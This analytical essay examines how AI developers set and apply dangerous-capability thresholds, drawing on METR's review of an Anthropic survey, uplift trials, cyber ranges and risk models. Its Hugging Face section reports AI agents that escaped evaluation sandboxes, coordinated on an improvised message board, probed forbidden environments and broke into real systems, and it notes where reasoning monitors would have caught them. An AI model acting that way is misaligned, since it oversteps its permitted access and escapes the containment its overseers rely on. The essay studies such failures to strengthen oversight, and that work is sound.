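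METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven participants chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

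METR found several faults in the survey. Anthropic had told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and had labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed any of the eleven who had misread the question and given an answer that implied less. METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

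The worst fault was the list of possible answers, which made someone who thought there was a 45% chance of the model replacing a researcher tick the same box as someone who thought the chance was zero. A company that intends to act on a 1% chance, as the cost rule can require, would learn almost nothing useful from that box. METR recommended adding an option for "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

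METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the survey inadequate to establish it. It was persuaded instead by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the potential for groupthink and social pressure among colleagues. The survey respondents worked for the company whose product they were judging, whereas Goldberg's psychologists had no stake in the diagnoses.

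### What "cannot rule out" changes

A company can put the burden of proof on either side. It can add safeguards if it has shown that a model is dangerous, or add them unless it has shown that the model is safe. The two rules differ only for models whose tests come out unclear, but there may be many of those. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
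|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 1 | 60 |
| Unclear | 4 | 27 |
| Clearly dangerous | 5 | 3 |

If the company requires proof of danger before adding safeguards, it safeguards eight models, three of them safe, and misses five dangerous ones. If it instead safeguards every model not proven safe, it safeguards 39, 30 of them safe, and misses one dangerous model. The stricter rule catches four more dangerous models but produces 27 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional dangerous model caught. It is the better rule for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is when the risk is a pandemic.

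The stricter rule also gives the company a better reason to test, because a developer that must prove its model is safe has to either test it well or apply the safeguards. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a developer could avoid them by testing poorly. Testing also takes longer as models approach a threshold, so a developer that waited for proof of danger could release a dangerous model before its staff finished testing. If Anthropic had waited for such proof, it would have released Opus 4 with ordinary protections.

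False alarms still have drawbacks. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to block some legitimate requests and to use a moderate amount of extra computing power. False alarms about cyberattacks probably do more harm, because the people a company turns away may be trying to fix security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work and warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

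The stricter rule stops distinguishing between models once the tests saturate. If all 100 models in the example had unclear results, a company demanding proof of safety would safeguard every one. Anthropic is close to this position in biology. In its February 2026 policy review, it reported that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It also said that passing these tests does not show the risk is high. It had hoped that more evidence, including a long laboratory trial, would help, but the results were still ambiguous. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated.

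Safeguarding every new model may well be right for biology, and it is consistent. But if every model gets safeguards by default, the wording of the threshold hardly matters.

Anthropic treated AI research differently. The tests had saturated there as well, but the company used the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold instead of acting as though the model had crossed it. This made little practical difference, since the ASL-3 security that crossing would have required was already in place, and Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. But it shows that "cannot rule out" depends on someone's judgment of how much evidence is enough. Anthropic accepted the answers of 16 colleagues as enough for AI research, but did not accept an uplift below the acceptable line as enough in the other case.

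### Who can overrule the verdict

The companies' policies specify who makes these judgments and who can change them.

| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Staff, who write a report on the model | Staff, who write a report on all current models every three to six months |
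| Decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| Can intervene | The board may reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, see the decision before the company proceeds | The board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose |

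OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, usually for a year at a time. They can reject its recommendations or decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra did not mention the group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the leaders followed it or how divided the group was.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. The company now commits to an outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important details and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over the AI research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below the threshold, the report doesn't get the outside review most likely to catch the mistake, unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. METR's review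 of the survey was part of a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not remove anything.

### Whether other assessors would agree

Meehl's definition of a mechanical rule suggests testing capability thresholds by giving two groups of qualified people the same evaluation results, keeping the groups apart, and counting how often they reach the same verdict. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

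METR's review comes nearest to an independent judgment of the same evidence, but METR had seen Anthropic's conclusion before it started and had evidence from its own tests. There are a few hints that agreement between judges would be modest. Anthropic reported low scoring reliability on the 33 questions about biological weapons because human experts had graded the answers, even though the experts had a marking guide for each question. Judges have no such guide for an overall verdict on a model. In the system card for Opus 4.6, staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but the range is very wide for people using the same model at the same company.

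A company could measure how consistently people apply the thresholds without any outcome data. It could remove the names from its old evaluation reports, add some invented reports to enlarge the sample, and send the full set to two panels of biologists. The result would be a measure of Rs, the consistency term in the lens model equation. If the panels often disagreed, at least one of them would often be wrong.

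### Thresholds as commitments

Defenders of the policies can accept most of these criticisms. They see a threshold as a promise that the company will have certain protections ready by the time its models reach a certain ability, not as a forecast of harm comparable to the forecasts of grades from Sarbin's equation. Because of the promise, staff start building the protections early, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. A threshold set slightly too high or too low would serve both purposes nearly as well as a correct one.

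Anthropic's own review is a fair test of this defence because the company described what it hoped its policy would achieve and how each hope turned out.

| What Anthropic hoped for | What it reports two and a half years later |
|---|---|
| Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching models | They built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content, and ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost |
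| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and lawmakers later drew on the same principles |
| Crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risks | This had some effect but largely failed |
| Governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels | Government action has been slow, especially at the federal level in the US |

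The first result supports the defence fairly well, although it is Anthropic's account of its own success and nobody knows what the company would have built without a policy. Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 before it knew that any model needed it, which is what a commitment is supposed to make people do. If the threshold is a deadline rather than a forecast, the decision to protect Opus 4 before testing it looks like a success rather than a failure to apply the rule.

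The third result is more damaging. Anthropic had planned to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could only say that it was unable to rule the danger out. That standard works well for deciding on precautions inside a company but is a poor way to convince outsiders, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty made its case to others weak.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, summarises one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher levels would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The ASL-3 decision did not test this incentive, because the safeguards were affordable and nearly ready. Williams and Freund think it better to admit such limits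 than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They also note that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that the company still largely evaluates itself under the new policy.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a safety commitment only if they can tell when it applies. METR could catch the misreported survey because it had access to the questions and to details of the follow-up, and even then it finished in April, more than two months after Anthropic released the model. For the public, "significantly help" is much harder to check than a specified score on a named test. If thresholds are valuable as commitments, companies should want them to be as mechanical as possible, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate, because everyone could still tell from a mediocre test with a fixed pass mark when the safeguards were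 required. Anthropic's first policy, which named its tests in advance, was closer to that than the current one.

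## Evidence that stands in for outcome data

A named test with a fixed pass mark would let outsiders see whether a company had kept its safety commitment. The commitment protects people only if the test is relevant to the danger, and checking that requires evidence about harm. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes, but a company could try to use cybercrime figures, laboratory trials, simulated attacks, risk models or forecasts instead.

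### What a stand-in has to do

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the result researchers care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. A surrogate is useful only if changes in it go with changes in the real outcome, and a plausible surrogate can fail this test. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more of these heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died.

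A rule about AI models usually depends on at least two correlations. A test score has to correlate with a stand-in for attacks, such as how often novices succeed at laboratory work, and the stand-in has to correlate with attacks. If both correlations are .60, which is fairly strong, the score may still be unrelated to attacks, because the correlation between them could be anything from −.28 to 1. If both are .90, it must be at least .62. Evidence close to real harm is valuable because it leaves fewer correlations to guess.

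### Cybercrime and AI-assisted attacks

Cybercrime is the main area where real losses accumulate every year. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Many victims never report, so Anterola and colleagues treat this total as a lower bound. The $500 billion worldwide estimate in their risk model adds global spending on security to figures scaled up from one survey of British businesses and one of American individuals.

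These totals are too crude to show the effect of one AI model. The uncertainty in the worldwide total is many times larger than the harm that Anterola and colleagues expect one model to add. The total also includes spending on defence, so it would rise if frightened companies bought more protection, even if nobody attacked them.

Reports of individual attacks are more useful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic's investigators uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies.

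Such reports can help experts choose cues, since they show which abilities attackers actually used. They can't supply weights or a cut-off, because investigators write up the attacks they catch and seldom the cases where somebody tried a model without success. The parole board would have the same problem if it kept files only on people who came back to prison. It might notice that most had earlier convictions, but it couldn't tell how many people with earlier convictions had not come back.

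### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models through hard hacking exercises inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

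This single event can't establish a rate, but it is good evidence of how far off OpenAI's expectations were. Staff had tested the sandbox and relied on it. During these evaluations, OpenAI was not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

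There were earlier signs too. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, but much of the danger here came from the circumstances. The main exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks kept going and looked for answers in places they should not have accessed. I doubt many experts writing a hacking threshold in 2025 would have listed "share of test questions with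 no known solution" as a cue.

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during these exercises. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A rule based only on ability would produce the same result for both set-ups.

Smaller violations may be the best data for fitting a rule, because they are much more common than break-ins. OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe forbidden parts of their environment became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the July model. A developer could count such attempts in every run and estimate which test scores or training conditions predict them. The developer would still need to show that the models with many small violations are the ones that later cause large ones.

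### Novices in a laboratory

Controlled trials of uplift are further removed from harm, since nobody in them is trying to hurt anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

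| | Internet and AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished the core tasks, and AI had no detectable effect on this. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting novices' success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

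In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached more of the intermediate steps, 21 of the 22 tracked. These results most likely reflect a modest benefit from AI.

The models helped less than benchmarks would suggest. Those in the trial did very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts, yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. In Anthropic's own trial, Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to these novices, multiplied scores on written weapon plans by 2.53. Written plans are a surrogate for laboratory work, and the two trials together give some reason to think they overstate the help, though the trials differ in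 too many ways to estimate by how much.

The evidence is also old. The trial used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in mid-2025, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing Opus 4.6. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which probably stop many real attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies whose models were tested, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, though neither had authority over the design.

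A trial like this yields one figure for one generation of models. Fitting weights would take dozens of trials on models with different test scores, each with a hundred or more volunteers. Even a handful of trials could expose a cue that does not work. The 2026 trial is already evidence against using "beats experts on a written biology test" as a cut-off, at least as a measure of help to complete beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with some training may get more from a model because they can spot its mistakes.

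### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a copy of a computer network that testers have a model attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use, and estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

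Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Using 3 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 would halve the added ransomware losses in the risk model by Anterola and colleagues, to $6 billion a year.

AISI warned that its range was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

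The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

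GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, but Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, where they reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data. Conditions in the July intrusion were very different because agents shared discoveries on the message board, and the internal model did most of the damage. Still, a company that treated failure on Zero Energy as proof of safety would have cleared a model that had already helped break into a real company.

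Testers can easily run cyber ranges on every new model, so ranges are the easiest stand-in to fit a rule to. A researcher could, for example, find the score on short hacking puzzles that predicts a model will finish a range, and use that score as a cut-off. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Nobody has yet fitted a rule that links finishing a range to break-ins at real organisations.

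### Risk models and where their numbers come from

Risk models use estimates for the links that lack data. Anterola and colleagues took the structure of theirs from 2025 papers by Barrett and colleagues and by Murray and colleagues, who set out six steps from describing a scenario to estimating expected harm. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are less reliable. Anterola and colleagues report that the evidence is strongest for total losses from cybercrime and weakest for how much it matters who can use a model. When an attack has several stages, the model multiplies the chances of getting through each, so small errors compound. Five stages at 50% each give a 3.1% chance of success, while five at 60% give 7.8%.

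Averaging over different kinds of attacker can cause a larger error. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass each of five stages 90% of the time, and half are beginners who pass each stage 10% of the time. Estimating the average pass rate separately for each stage gives 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives an overall success rate of 3.1%. But about 30% of attacks would succeed, nearly all of them by experts. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their stage probabilities do not distinguish between kinds of attacker.

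Jackson and colleagues propose a different kind of risk model, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table showing how its probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. New evidence about one variable can change the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as a worked example, and criticise existing company thresholds as "weakly connected to empirical evidence".

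An invented example shows how evidence changes the estimates in such a network. Experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives phishers serious help. If it does, they expect it to pass a certain test 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 30%. The model passes, and the chance of serious help rises to 43%. The experts also see a 50% chance that phishing losses will jump within a year if the help is serious, and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the test result raises the forecast of a jump from 18% to 27%. If losses do jump, the chance that the model was giving serious help rises to 79%.

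Risk models are attractive because real outcomes can correct the experts' estimates. Until those outcomes arrive, every number is an expert's guess. The Leeds program for diagnosing abdominal pain was much less accurate when it used clinicians' estimates instead of patient data, and those clinicians had at least seen such patients. A risk model does make the guesses visible, so critics can challenge a particular estimate, such as a 30% probability, as well as the conclusion. But it is still an expert-written rule in numerical form, and errors in the estimates carry over to its cut-off.

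### Forecasts that somebody has scored

Of these kinds of evidence, forecasts are the least direct evidence of harm, since they measure only what people expect. But forecasts about nearer events can be checked. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

| | Forecast | Expected successes | Actual successes |
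|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 9 of 76 | 5 of 76 |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 21 of 77 | 4 of 77 |

The forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. The forecasters' estimate that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely was better than it looks, because it is still inside the trial's interval. The researchers' planning figures were further off, at 40% success with AI and 19% without. Specialists also misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which normally takes hands-on teaching, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

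In cybersecurity, by contrast, experts underestimated AI. AISI expected its hardest cyber range to last longer, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke out. If experts always overestimated AI, a company could lower the assumptions behind its thresholds by a fixed amount, as a bank corrects for a manager who always overstates next year's sales. Because the errors run in both directions, a fixed correction won't work. A company could still track experts' accuracy and give more weight to the biologists and hackers whose short-range predictions come true.

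### Testing a cyber threshold against later incidents

Researchers could test a cyber threshold almost as Meehl's successors tested formulas. Before each model's release, testers would turn off its safeguards and record a few cues, such as the number of cyber range steps it completed, its score on hacking puzzles and the cost of a successful attack. They would fix the rule for combining these cues in advance, and equal weights would be enough. They would also ask a panel of experts to rate the model's danger from the same results. For the next year, investigators who had not seen either prediction would count confirmed incidents in which attackers relied on that model. This blinding matters because the staff in Wittman's hospital probably let the original forecasts influence their final ratings.

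The researchers would need to adjust the count for how many people use each model, since a popular one will turn up in more crimes. At the end, they could compare the rule and the panel, which would give the first measure of how well either predicts harm from AI.

Safeguards are the first serious obstacle because they change the outcome the rule is meant to predict. In a hypothetical set of 20 models, the rule flags five.

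| | Models | Incidents per model without safeguards | Incidents per model after the company acts on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 200 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The rule identified the dangerous models perfectly, and safeguards then cut their incidents 100-fold. Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the rule had confused the dangerous models with the safe ones. Doctors face the same problem when a warning score prompts treatment and the patient survives, because the warning can then look mistaken.

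Several methods could partly remedy this. Companies could count blocked attempts as well as successful attacks, since a filter that stops a request also records it. Researchers could compare only models with similar safeguards, or focus on models that anyone can download, since users can remove their safeguards. A company could also apply a stricter filter to a random half of its accounts and compare the two halves, though no company should do this where the looser filter might allow a disaster.

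The shortage of models is harder to fix. If a study used one model from each of the twelve companies with a published policy and found a correlation of .50 between the rule's scores and incidents, the 95% interval would run from −.10 to .83. The rule could then predict incidents very well or not at all, even though .50 is higher than most of the formulas in the hiring studies achieved. A study would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .50, and about 85 for one of .30. Splitting incidents by type of attack gives more data points, but results from the same model are not independent.

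Scores also rise with nearly every release. If criminals use AI more each year too, any rising score will correlate with incidents, even if it measures something unrelated to crime, such as knowledge of poetry. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare models released within a few months of each other, which leaves even fewer models.

Even a successful study would mostly validate the rule for ordinary crime. OpenAI's thresholds concern far larger harms, and a rule that predicts ransomware may or may not predict an attack on a power grid. Data on common incidents would therefore be another surrogate for data on those larger harms, although a far better one than results from a cyber range.

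### Why the same design fails for engineered pandemics

For pandemics, a year of investigation would almost certainly find no AI-assisted epidemic for any model, whatever its score, so every rule would look equally good. Waiting longer barely helps. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.1% and another at 0.5%, the chance of twenty years without one is 98% on the first estimate and 90% on the second, which is hardly enough to choose between them. Even an epidemic, which the rule is meant to prevent, would leave the right cut-off largely unsettled.

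Counting attempts to make weapons might work a little better, since police sometimes catch the people who try. But there are few such cases, governments keep many of the details secret, and investigators may never learn what a chatbot contributed.

Biologists could still test the early links of the chain. Repeating the novice trial every year with the latest models, and with enough people to detect a doubling, would show within several years whether written tests predict success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues recommend this kind of continuous testing. No acceptable experiment exists for the later links, from growing a virus to making and releasing a working weapon, so a company has only its specialists' opinions on those.
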